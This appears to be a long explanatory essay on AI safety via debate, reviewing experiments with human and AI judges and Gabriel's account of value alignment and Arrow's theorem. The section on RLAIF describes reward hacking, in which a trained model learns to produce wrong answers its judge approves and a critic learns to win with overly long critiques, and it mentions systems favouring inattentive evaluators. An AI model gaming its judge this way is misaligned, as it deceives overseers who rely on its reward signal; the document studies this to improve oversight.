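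She and Irving present the threshold as a guess. It could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many. If it exists, they did not know whether most people were above or below it.

Irving and Askell took some encouragement from research on forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some amateurs, whom he called superforecasters, predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability also improved other forecasters' accuracy for a year or more. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges" in a similar way.

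### Experiments without AI

Language models in 2019 could not sustain a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. An experimental psychologist could run such a study without a background in machine learning. The study would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Picking debaters at random would not show this, because honesty might stop winning once dishonest debaters had more practice.

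Choosing the task is difficult. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but an experimenter has to know the right answer to tell whether the judge found it. The wrong answer must be plausible, or the honest debater will win just because the other answer is obviously wrong. A full proof should be too long to fit into the debate, since otherwise one debater could write it out and ignore the other. The judge needs at least one fact to check, so a coin toss that only the debaters saw would not work. Human liars must also not give themselves away by their tone of voice or slow replies, since an AI system would not.

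Irving and Askell informally tried two kinds of task, one with a photograph that the judge could not see and one with questions from the debaters' own field.

| Requirement | Hidden photograph | Expert question |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter knows the true answer | Yes | Approximately, where experts agree |
| The judge can check some facts | One pixel from each debater | A sentence or paragraph from Wikipedia |
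| Liars do not give themselves away | No, a judge can easily expose them | Partly, if judges read a finished transcript |
| There are enough questions and debaters | Yes | Difficult, as experts are costly and may lie badly |
| The task resembles real uses of AI | No | Yes |

In the photograph task, two debaters looked at a picture of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about which it was. They could mark rectangles and describe what was inside, and each could reveal one pixel at the end. In one game, the honest debater pointed to a long, floppy ear, and the liar marked a part of it that looked pointed, like a cat's ear. The honest debater replied that if the liar were right, part of the head would appear in a spot that showed only brick. After one more exchange, the liar resigned. Honest debaters won most of the time. However, a judge could have exposed the liar without a debate by giving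 each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. People find it hard to invent details that fast, but an AI system might not.

The expert debates used theoretical computer science. In an early one, even the layperson who was present throughout sided with the liar, after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater did not notice the misunderstanding and never corrected it. For the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions. The liar described an algorithm that supposedly solved it quickly. The honest debater quoted Wikipedia's statement that probabilities always add up to one and showed that the liar's did not, and every judge identified the liar.

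One moment in the transcript bears on Irving and Askell's central claim, though they do not treat the transcript as data. The honest expert was sure that the algorithm failed but could not say exactly where without a calculation that neither debater had done. Refuting the lie took more work than telling it, and the honest expert needed a different argument.

They also suggested adapting existing experiments on bias. Bertrand and Mullainathan had answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving some applicants white-sounding names and others African American-sounding names, and the names changed how often employers replied. An experimenter could have two people debate whether to call an applicant back. An argument that relied on the name might lose because it looked plainly racist, or it might persuade judges who shared the prejudice.

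Irving and Askell also want to know how well people judge without training, how to identify good judges, and whether someone who judges well in one field also judges well in another. They ask what training helps, which questions people answer best, whether calm debates are easier to judge than emotional ones, and whether groups do better than individuals. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of eleven judges is right 60 per cent of the time and they decide independently, a majority vote is right about 75 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 25 per cent if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time. Voting also gives little protection against a bias that all the judges share.

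### Whether the results would carry over

Irving and Askell worry most that an experiment would suggest that debate is safe when it is not. Human debaters may be poor liars because they dislike lying or lack practice. The honest side could then win every debate between humans but still lose to an AI system trained on millions of games. They call this gap between human and AI debaters a fundamental problem because nobody can test future systems today.

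"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" gives three replies. Comparisons may carry over even when absolute results do not, so researchers could trust the finding that one form of debate is better than another without trusting either completely. Failures are also informative, because a method that fails against human liars is unlikely to do better against more capable ones. And knowledge about judges should remain useful as the technology changes. AISI's current agenda gives this last point some support. AISI takes some of its questions about evaluators from the 2019 paper, including whether to give more weight to evaluators who express more confidence, and it still suggests using human participants where language models cannot yet carry out a method. Later experiments have found weaknesses in debate itself, such as arguments whose flaws are very hard to locate.

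### Too many social scientists, or too few methods

OpenAI planned to hire social scientists to work on these experiments full time. In the second half of 2019, a team that included Irving took the research further, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. But in July 2022 Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, warned on the Effective Altruism Forum that many people had misread the call. Gates thought the paper described a job for a few researchers with doctorates in quantitative cognitive science who could program and run experiments alongside machine-learning researchers, and estimated that there were between zero and two such jobs a year. Gates advised most other social scientists who wanted to reduce risks from AI to consider work such as governance, operations or community building.

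The paper itself is broader than this. Irving and Askell list economics, political science, social psychology and law among the relevant fields, and say the human experiments do not require a machine-learning background. They also thought a large project might eventually need tens of thousands of people as judges, and many researchers to work with them. Gates's reading is closer to Askell's talk, in which she asked for experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists and behavioural economists. One reviewer of Gates's draft also objected that the number of posts is a poor measure of how much useful work there is. Funding has grown since then. In 2025 AISI's Alignment Fund awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and cognitive scientists were among those eligible to apply.

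In *AI’s social sciences deficit*, Sloane and Moss (2019) argue that technologists who want help with harmful AI, or with aligning AI to human values, should draw on the whole of social science, including qualitative methods such as interviews and close observation of people in their ordinary surroundings. They call it misguided to frame social issues only in quantitative terms, as things to measure in a laboratory, because AI "fails them in real life, with real consequences".

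Gates assumes a different definition of alignment from Sloane and Moss. Gates treats governance as an alternative to direct research on AI safety, which makes sense if that research is about getting a system to do what people want. Sloane and Moss start from evidence that AI can worsen inequality and discrimination, so their concern is closer to sociotechnical alignment. In the housing office, an experiment with caseworkers could reveal that they prefer reassuring answers, but researchers would have to follow tenants after they left the website to learn that one had read a discouraging answer and given up her claim. Following tenants would be central to alignment research on a sociotechnical definition, whereas on a narrow definition it would be valuable research on a different problem.

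Part of the disagreement remains even on a narrow definition. Irving and Askell say that their work is closer to engineering than to most social science. A company can train its judges, dismiss the unreliable ones and control their working conditions, so an artificial setting is less of a drawback than it would be in a study of everyday life. This is a good reply for a company with vetted, full-time judges, but a weaker one for six caseworkers who compare answers between telephone calls. Irving and Askell's early expert debate also shows the use of qualitative evidence. Counting verdicts would have recorded a wrong answer but missed the useful finding that the judge had misunderstood the question.

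### The label and the skill

The experiments that Irving and Askell propose require someone who can design a fair test of human judgement, recruit suitable participants and analyse the results. Many experimental psychologists and behavioural economists can do this, but economic theorists and political historians usually cannot, although they may also work in social science departments.

Askell's training was in philosophy. She said in her talk that formal ethics made her sensitive to problems such as how to combine people's judgements, and that philosophy of science had been unexpectedly helpful for thinking about experiments. But she thought philosophy was less useful for running experiments than people might think, and asked for applicants with experimental backgrounds.

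Employers can also test for the wrong skill. Gates reports that when someone applied to DeepMind for a job helping with human experiments, the early questions covered neural networks and coding but not research with human participants. Someone could pass those interviews and still miss a flaw in an experiment, such as judges spotting liars by how slowly they typed.

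## Experiments with human judges, and whether AI judges can replace them

By 2024, language models argued well enough to replace the human debaters that Irving and Askell had planned to use. Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue over reading-comprehension questions in front of non-expert human judges who had not seen the passage. The judges answered correctly up to 88 per cent of the time.

The hidden passage probably explains part of this result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage in such experiments weakens when judges can read the passage themselves. The debaters may have helped mostly by finding the lines that settled the question. That is useful, but a person checking an AI system's proof or program can usually see all of it and still can't tell whether it is right. Later experiments have looked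 at other reasons people judge badly.

### Judges with prior beliefs

People often have an opinion before they hear any argument. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues studied this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using claims about COVID-19. They screened 650 people and kept 68, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judge marked a claim true or false, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds of argument, and answered again. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, where the evaluator hears only the model's own case.

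There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Judges' prior beliefs | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

The consultancy results are a bad sign for evaluators who hear only one side. When the lone adviser argued for a false answer against a judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 49 per cent of the time. Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying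 50 per cent.

The study is less informative about bias than its design suggests. Sceptics began almost as accurate as everyone else, so their beliefs can't have misled them much on these particular claims. Debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy among sceptics is also uncertain, since the paper reports a p-value of 0.2 in its text but one below 0.01 in a figure caption. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect.) And each judge took part in several sessions, so the 448 sessions are not independent.

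### A model that is usually right

A judge can easily do better than an adviser that is wrong half the time, because always trusting it is no more accurate than flipping a coin. But real evaluators know that the model is right more often than they are, and may simply defer to it.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people online and gave them questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. Participants were told that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and then everyone talked to the model freely. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer matters most, but it gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked the model's longer answers by searching the web, and some also got research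 guidance from the model. With or without this guidance, people became more confident in the answers, including the incorrect ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who chatted with a language model outperformed both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded simply by answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't. This strategy works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, but it gives them no way to tell when a model that knows more than they do is wrong.

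Given these results, an experiment on oversight needs to do more than show that a method beats consultancy with a random adviser, because the method can still be worse than believing whatever the model says. For the housing office, the experiment should test whether a caseworker with some form of assistance catches errors that she would miss if she approved everything.

### The 2026 experiment with 507 people

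*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three human studies, and its numbers require the most careful interpretation. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Few people know much about these subjects, and about half of the participants began with the wrong general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Unlike Rahman's judges, each participant saw only one debate, so nobody could carry over what they had learnt from an earlier one.

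The 507 participants were split across five conditions: consultancy, debate alone, debate followed by a question on a related topic, debate followed by discussion with other people, and debate followed by discussion with two AI models. With debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.61 per cent (p = .028). With consultancy, it went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, which is no real change.

The debate group gained 16 points, but it started well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so its score would have risen towards 50 even if the judges had ignored the debate and guessed again. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 right after it. Ninety-two coin tosses produce 53 or more heads about 9 per cent of the time, so it is not clear that the judges ended up better than chance. The consultancy percentages fit a group of 80, of whom 39 were right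 at the end. On a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two groups' final scores about one time in four.

Even so, debate probably helps untrained people somewhat. Rahman and colleagues also found a gain, using different claims and an older model. These studies don't establish how large the benefit is.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related topics. Suppose a judge who believes that supersonic aircraft never really existed reads a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, and then has to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate corrected her general belief, she should get the question about the accident right too. In this condition, 58.43 per cent of judges answered the related question correctly, compared with 50.56 per cent who had answered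 a different question correctly beforehand.

Tested against chance, that result has a p-value of 1.0, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 49 to 67 per cent. The p-value can be exactly 1.0 because researchers who run many tests adjust each p-value upwards, to a maximum of 1, to allow for tests that succeed by luck. This p-value therefore doesn't support the claim that something transferred, though it doesn't prove that nothing did.

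Carro and colleagues also argue that accuracy was nearly the same on the related question as on the debated one, and that a test found no significant difference. This doesn't show that the two accuracies are equal, because the interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 points in the other. Whether a correction carries over from the debated claim to related ones is still an open question. If it doesn't, overseers will need a separate debate for almost everything they judge.

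### The case for AI judges

The call for social scientists depends on human evaluators supplying the training signal. If a model compares the answers instead, developers need to know much less about how people judge. Developers already use models this way in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model scores outputs that mostly go unread by people. A laboratory could use its most recent model to judge its next one. The housing company could replace the six caseworkers with a judge model that isn't affected by fatigue and costs almost nothing per answer.

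The human studies give the objection some support. Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges, and those with humanlike personas were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debate, against 70.1 per cent for people. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, AI judges without an assigned belief averaged about 80 per cent accuracy before reading any debate, while people averaged 48 per cent. A developer who only wants accurate verdicts on questions like these would clearly do better with AI judges.

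Whether a weaker model can judge a stronger one is harder to settle. Elasky and colleagues asked a judge model whether a stronger model's answer to a problem was right. In one condition the stronger model defended its answer, and in the other a critic also took part and could agree or disagree. The problems were programming tasks and visual logic puzzles whose answers a program can check.

The judges' scores were measured in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that approves them all is right 60 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 is below 0.4.

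Debate raised the score by between 7 and 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have approved. Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that were met in the successful pairings but not in the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. With only five pairings, they treat this as a hypothesis. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

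That study tested judges on finished models. Training is a harder test, because the model being trained can learn to produce wrong answers that its judge approves, which developers call reward hacking. Suppose 70 of 100 draft answers from the housing assistant are accurate. At first the judge model approves 65 of the accurate answers and 15 of the wrong ones. After more training, the assistant is no more accurate but has learned to write answers the judge is likely to approve, and the judge now approves 68 accurate answers and 27 wrong ones. On the company's charts, the approval rate has risen from 80 to 95 per cent.

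To detect this, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tracked how closely the judge's verdicts followed the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here TP is the number of correct answers the judge approves, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it approves, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the housing example, the judge's score falls from 0.49 to 0.15.

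Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a smaller Gemini model as judge. Without debate, the reward kept rising while the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as in the housing example, but this time accuracy also fell. In the debate version, one model learnt both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without debate and 77.3 per cent when a program supplied the correct verdicts.

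The stability matters more than the two-point gain. In a field without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse with further training. Debate needed an extra restriction to achieve this. In early runs, the critic learnt to write very long critiques, which impressed the judge and won almost every time. The researchers fixed this with a limit of up to 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction the critic would probably end up fooling the judge.

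### Why the studies of AI judges disagree

Carro and colleagues' results are more mixed than their paper's title, which suggests that weaker models, unlike people, cannot use debate. Among judges with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent, which was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When the researchers told the judges to hold a true or false general belief, debate significantly improved GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the other three proprietary models.

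The models also had a different task from the people. A person who is wrong about black holes usually lacks information, and a debate can supply it. A language model's training data probably already included the relevant facts. The models that were wrong were mostly wrong because the researchers had instructed them to answer from an assigned perspective. They were also instructed to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that stuck to its belief may just have been following the first instruction.

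Seen this way, the findings of Carro and colleagues fit reasonably well with those of Elasky and colleagues, in which a judge gained only when the critic could tell it something it didn't already know. The comparison isn't exact, because Elasky's critic could agree with a correct answer, whereas Carro's debaters had to defend whatever statement they were given, so one of them always argued for something false, with the same skill as its opponent. A programming task also gives the judge something to check, such as an input that makes the program fail, while a claim about energy policy gives a judge who can't look anything up less to check.

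Debate can help both human and AI judges, though researchers are only starting to identify the conditions under which it does. The evidence does not show that people are better judges than models, and on factual questions models are often much more accurate than people before any debate takes place. The objection that AI judges could replace people is therefore strong for mathematics, code and well-documented facts, but much weaker for questions without known correct answers.

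### The human work that remains

Kenton and colleagues could see their judge failing because mathematics problems have known answers, which they kept out of the training and used only to measure the result. A company that trains an assistant to summarise long documents or weigh competing interests has no such answers. It can learn whether its judge model is reliable only by comparing some of the model's verdicts with judgements it has better reason to trust, and at present those have to come from people.

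Human judges can be wrong too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that on vague tasks that are hard to supervise, human approval does not indicate correctness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop: if working with AI makes evaluators less attentive, training on their approval will favour systems that keep them inattentive. The paper recommends auditing approval against independent measures of oversight quality. In the housing office, that could mean planting answers with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the caseworkers catch. Designing the audit so that caseworkers can't tell planted errors from natural ones is a job for an experimental psychologist.

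People also have to tell the judge model what to look for. Elasky and colleagues observe that methods for fixing AI judges' faults often bring human experts back to write the grading criteria and select the data. Even in mathematics, Kenton and colleagues had to decide that the judge should assess the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. For the housing assistant, someone has to decide whether an accurate answer that frightens a tenant out of a valid claim is a good answer. An engineer who wrote the criteria from the published rules might miss that question, which a benefits adviser would know to ask.

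That last example is partly a question of value, and the experiments provide little evidence about such questions because every study described here used questions with a right answer. Carro and colleagues explain that subjective questions would need a different design and other measures, such as fairness. A judge model will produce a verdict on whether the assistant should mention a second benefit that costs the city money, but these experiments don't show whether that verdict deserves any weight.

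Automation therefore changes people's role more than it removes it. Fewer people compare answers, but each human judgement has more effect, since an error in the criteria or in the audit affects every verdict the judge model gives. *AI alignment is a human problem* (by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving) goes further, arguing that alignment is largely a human problem because human judgement enters at every stage, from choosing data to auditing finished systems. This shows that alignment needs the study of human judgement, but not that this study is central, since a model could develop hidden goals even under a perfect judge.

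### Which questions from 2019 have answers

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* bluntly asked whether people are good enough as judges. It seems that untrained members of the public judge factual claims a little better after reading short debates about them, but are still wrong 30 to 40 per cent of the time. A single judge with that error rate is too unreliable for anything important.

Groups may judge more accurately than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts after debate and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.83 to 65.28 per cent. This result comes from a reanalysis of data from the other conditions, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. Discussion among judges did not improve accuracy, which was 62.99 per cent beforehand and 62.20 per cent afterwards. Confidence may also help identify good judgements. Among people who had seen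 a debate, those who were at least 75 per cent confident were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for everyone.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that judges are independent. Copies of one AI model are not, which would explain a problem with panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. A judge that disagreed with the other two gave in more often when it was right (25.8 per cent) than when it was wrong (17.7 per cent). Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, with different personas, improved through discussion.

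Irving and Askell also suspected that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies. It did so with Claude Sonnet 4, making copies with a true belief more accurate and copies with a false belief less accurate. It did not with Rahman's sceptics, who gained as much from debate as the mainstream group did. But the sceptics weren't much mistaken to begin with, and Claude was following instructions, so neither result is a good test. None of these studies trained its judges, compared calm debates with emotional ones, or checked whether people who judge well in one field also judge well in another.

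Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a fallible person can safely accept a model's claim after a series of small checks. If the person carries out each check correctly 95 per cent of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten checks, even if the model always answers adequately. Their simulations used models in place of people, so researchers still need to measure whether 95 per cent is realistic and how quickly accuracy drops when people are tired. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe a similar gap in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*: psychologists have known for decades that an irrelevant extra option can change which of two things people prefer, but researchers have rarely applied such findings to people who rate open-ended text.

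The human studies required the skills that Irving and Askell asked for. Rahman and colleagues had to find people with opposing beliefs and balance the two groups. Carro and colleagues worked out in advance how many participants they needed, obtained ethical approval, and adjusted their tests to account for people who had deliberated in the same room. Their team included computer scientists and researchers from a neuroscience laboratory. The studies also required getting models to debate, but with current systems that takes mostly careful prompting. The studies by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues had no human participants and needed almost only machine-learning skills.

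Statistical judgement was scarcer than either. The claim that debate's benefits transfer to related topics appears next to a p-value of 1.0 in a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A reviewer trained in experimental psychology would probably object to that sentence and ask why the debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group.

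## Whose values count and the role of philosophy and political theory

Psychologists can test whether caseworkers notice a wrong income limit in the housing assistant's answers. They can't test whether the assistant should mention a second benefit that would help a tenant but cost the city money, because people who understand the case equally well may still disagree. That question is part of the normative problem, which value alignment includes but a narrow definition of alignment leaves to others.

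### One request, six targets

Gabriel's six alignment targets are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single request. Suppose the housing office runs a hardship fund, and a tenant who is behind on her rent types, "Get me the biggest payment you can." If she applies truthfully, she qualifies for either £900 in two weeks or £400 today. She has twice before chosen the smaller, immediate payment. She doesn't know that any grant above £600 would cut her rent support by more than she gained. She also gambles, doesn't want to stop, and would rather have the money paid into her own account. The fund can afford only one more grant this month, and a family with a baby has also applied because they face eviction tomorrow.

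| Target | The assistant does what | In this case it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | she tells it to do | invents a disability for her, which produces the biggest payment |
| Expressed intentions | she means it to do | applies for £900 |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour suggests she prefers | applies for £400 today |
| Informed preferences | she would want if she were rational and informed | applies for £600, paid into her account |
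| Interests | is objectively best for her | applies for £600, paid straight to her landlord |
| Values | it morally ought to do | leaves this month's grant to the family, if the worst-off should come first |

Gabriel objects to each of the first five. A system that takes instructions literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Intentions are better, but people sometimes intend harm, and a very fast system may have to act before anyone has formed an intention.

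Economists and machine-learning researchers are drawn to revealed preferences because they can observe behaviour, but many different goals fit the same behaviour. A tenant who takes a smaller sum now over a larger one later may be impatient, may have a bailiff at the door, or may doubt she would get the larger sum. Everyday choices also show little about what people would want in an emergency.

Even if an assistant read a person's preferences perfectly, they might not be a good guide to what it should do. People want things that harm them, and some want to control or hurt others. People with few opportunities may also become reconciled to having little, an observation by the economist Amartya Sen that Gabriel cites. A tenant who has been refused many times may stop asking, and an assistant that learnt from her behaviour would offer her less than it offers a more confident neighbour.

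Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning helps, but somebody must decide what counts as a correction, and they can't do that by observation alone. Information also doesn't remove harmful aims, since the tenant could know everything about gambling and still want to gamble. Her interests are a firmer basis, because people largely agree that health, shelter and education are good for someone. But stealing may be in a person's interest, and the tenant's interest in the grant doesn't show that she should get it before the family.

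The remaining target is values, by which Gabriel means principles that a person or a society holds about what ought to happen. Such principles can allow an assistant to pursue the other targets too. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets people do as they wish unless they harm someone else, so an assistant built on it would follow the tenant's wishes within that limit.

The relevant expertise depends on the target. Inferring what someone meant is mostly a problem for machine learning, with some help from the study of language. Economists have long studied revealed preferences, and philosophers, psychologists and economists all study well-being. The choice between the tenant and the family is a question of justice, which moral and political philosophers study.

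Whether anyone has to make that choice depends on how much they expect of alignment. Under what Gabriel calls a minimalist conception, developers tie the system to some plausible scheme of human value and avoid unsafe outcomes. Under a maximalist conception, they align it with the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. Of the six answers in the table, only the fraudulent claim clearly fails the minimalist test. A minimalist could let the housing office pick any of the other five, while a maximalist would need to know which is right. People who doubt that alignment needs philosophers may often be thinking of the minimalist conception. Gabriel thinks that conception is a sensible start, but that a safe and reliable system could still fall far short of what is best.

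### Why fair principles and not true ones

Gabriel gives two reasons to reject an obvious maximalist plan, which is to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. First, he says, every leading theory in Western philosophy either has implications in some cases that almost nobody can accept or leaves too much undecided, so none is likely to be the whole truth. Second, even someone who had found the truth could not expect to convince everyone else. People who reason well from the same evidence still hold different beliefs about how to live, which the political philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who disagreed, and Gabriel thinks this could end in domination.

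Some philosophers propose assigning each moral theory a probability and choosing the action that does best across all of them. Gabriel replies that this only moves the disagreement to the probabilities, since other people will reasonably assign different ones.

He therefore looks for a fair way to decide which principles AI should follow, given that people will keep disagreeing. He starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, and asks what principles they could agree on for AI specifically.

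That starting point is itself a moral claim, and someone who believes in a natural hierarchy of people will reject it, so the approach is not neutral. But it requires much less agreement than a complete moral theory would. A Catholic and a utilitarian can both accept, for different reasons, that neither should dictate to the other.

### Three ways to find them

Gabriel explores three methods. One is to look for principles that people with different outlooks already accept for their own reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are the obvious candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, or because rights protect people's welfare. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most decisions open. A right to housing would give the housing assistant more guidance, but fewer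 people support rights like this. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat people, so they fit a city office better than a private company's chatbot.

Agreement can also be shallower than it looks. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but differed over what these words required. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Political philosophers can say what would count as a real consensus, and human-rights lawyers know what states have signed, but it takes survey researchers and anthropologists to find out whether people in Lagos and Lima agree on what "fair" means.

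A second method is to consider what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they know neither their place in society nor their own moral beliefs and so can't favour themselves. Gabriel expects them to want safe AI and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of this view, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as value-aligned.

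A person behind the veil doesn't know whether they will be the tenant, a parent in the other family, or a taxpayer who pays for both. Rawls thought such a person would protect the worst-off, which favours the family. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment and concluded that the person would maximise average welfare, which might favour someone else. Philosophers are trained to find the assumptions behind this disagreement. Philosophers would also need to understand the technology, because Gabriel expects people to choose different principles for a personal assistant and for a system that helps run a welfare service.

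The third method is to combine people's actual views. A system could do this continuously from data on what people want, or people could settle the main principles through discussion and voting. Gabriel argues that voting, unlike the other methods, can give a decision legitimacy, because people who vote for a principle have actively endorsed it and not just been offered a good justification for it. Political scientists and organisers of citizens' assemblies know how to run such a process. The rule for combining the votes comes from social choice theory, a field shared by economists, mathematicians and philosophers.

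### When majorities go round in a circle

If a system has only one principal (a person on whose behalf it acts), there may be no competing values to combine. If it has many, even a simple majority vote can fail to produce an answer. Suppose a housing office asks 100 people what its assistant should do when a tenant qualifies for a benefit she hasn't asked about. The assistant can *tell* her about the benefit, *answer* only the question she asked, or *refer* her to a caseworker.

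| Group | People | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 40 | Tell | Answer | Refer |
| Taxpayers | 35 | Answer | Refer | Tell |
| Charity advisers | 25 | Refer | Tell | Answer |

All these rankings make sense. Tenants want the information and hate waiting for a caseworker. Taxpayers want to limit spending and expect few tenants to wait. Advisers trust a person most and think silence is the worst option.

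Tenants and advisers prefer telling to answering, so *tell* beats *answer* by 65 to 35. Tenants and taxpayers prefer answering to referring, so *answer* beats *refer* by 75 to 25. But taxpayers and advisers prefer referring to telling, so *refer* beats *tell* by 60 to 40. Whichever option the office picks, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

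The order of voting then decides the outcome. If the office first puts *tell* against *answer* and then puts the winner against *refer*, the result is *refer*. If it starts with *answer* against *refer*, the result is *tell*, and if it starts with *refer* against *tell*, the result is *answer*. An official who knew the rankings could get any result by choosing the order.

A points system avoids the circle. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, *answer* wins with 110 points, ahead of *tell* with 105 and *refer* with 85. But if the office drops *refer* from the ballot, *tell* wins because 65 of the 100 people prefer it to *answer*, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two options.

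The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no cleverer rule can remove every problem of this kind. Let $R_i$ be person $i$'s ranking of at least three options, and let a rule $F$ turn the rankings of two or more people into one ranking for the group:

$$F(R_1, R_2, \ldots, R_n) = R$$

No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- it works for every combination of individual rankings and always gives a consistent group ranking, with no circles;
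- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person's preferences always decide the result.

Pairwise majority voting breaks the condition about consistency, and the points system breaks the one about irrelevant options.

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, so it does not prove that fair collective decisions are impossible, although people sometimes read it that way. Many real combinations cause no trouble. For example, if the options lie along a line, such as how much money to spend, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, majority votes will not form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The theorem also covers only rules based on rankings. A rule could instead add up how much each person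 stands to gain or lose, but someone would then have to decide how a tenant's gain compares with a taxpayer's loss, which is partly a moral question.

Because of Arrow's theorem, developers cannot simply collect everyone's rankings and leave the rest to mathematics. They have to give up one of the theorem's conditions, and the proof does not determine which. Mathematicians can work out the consequences of each choice, but whether those consequences are acceptable is a matter for political argument. Gabriel adds that individuals' preferences are often inconsistent and vary with how the options are described, so the rankings that the rule needs may not exist. Developers who train a model on many people's comparisons are already combining preferences, whether or not they think of their method as a voting rule.

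### Aligned relative to whom

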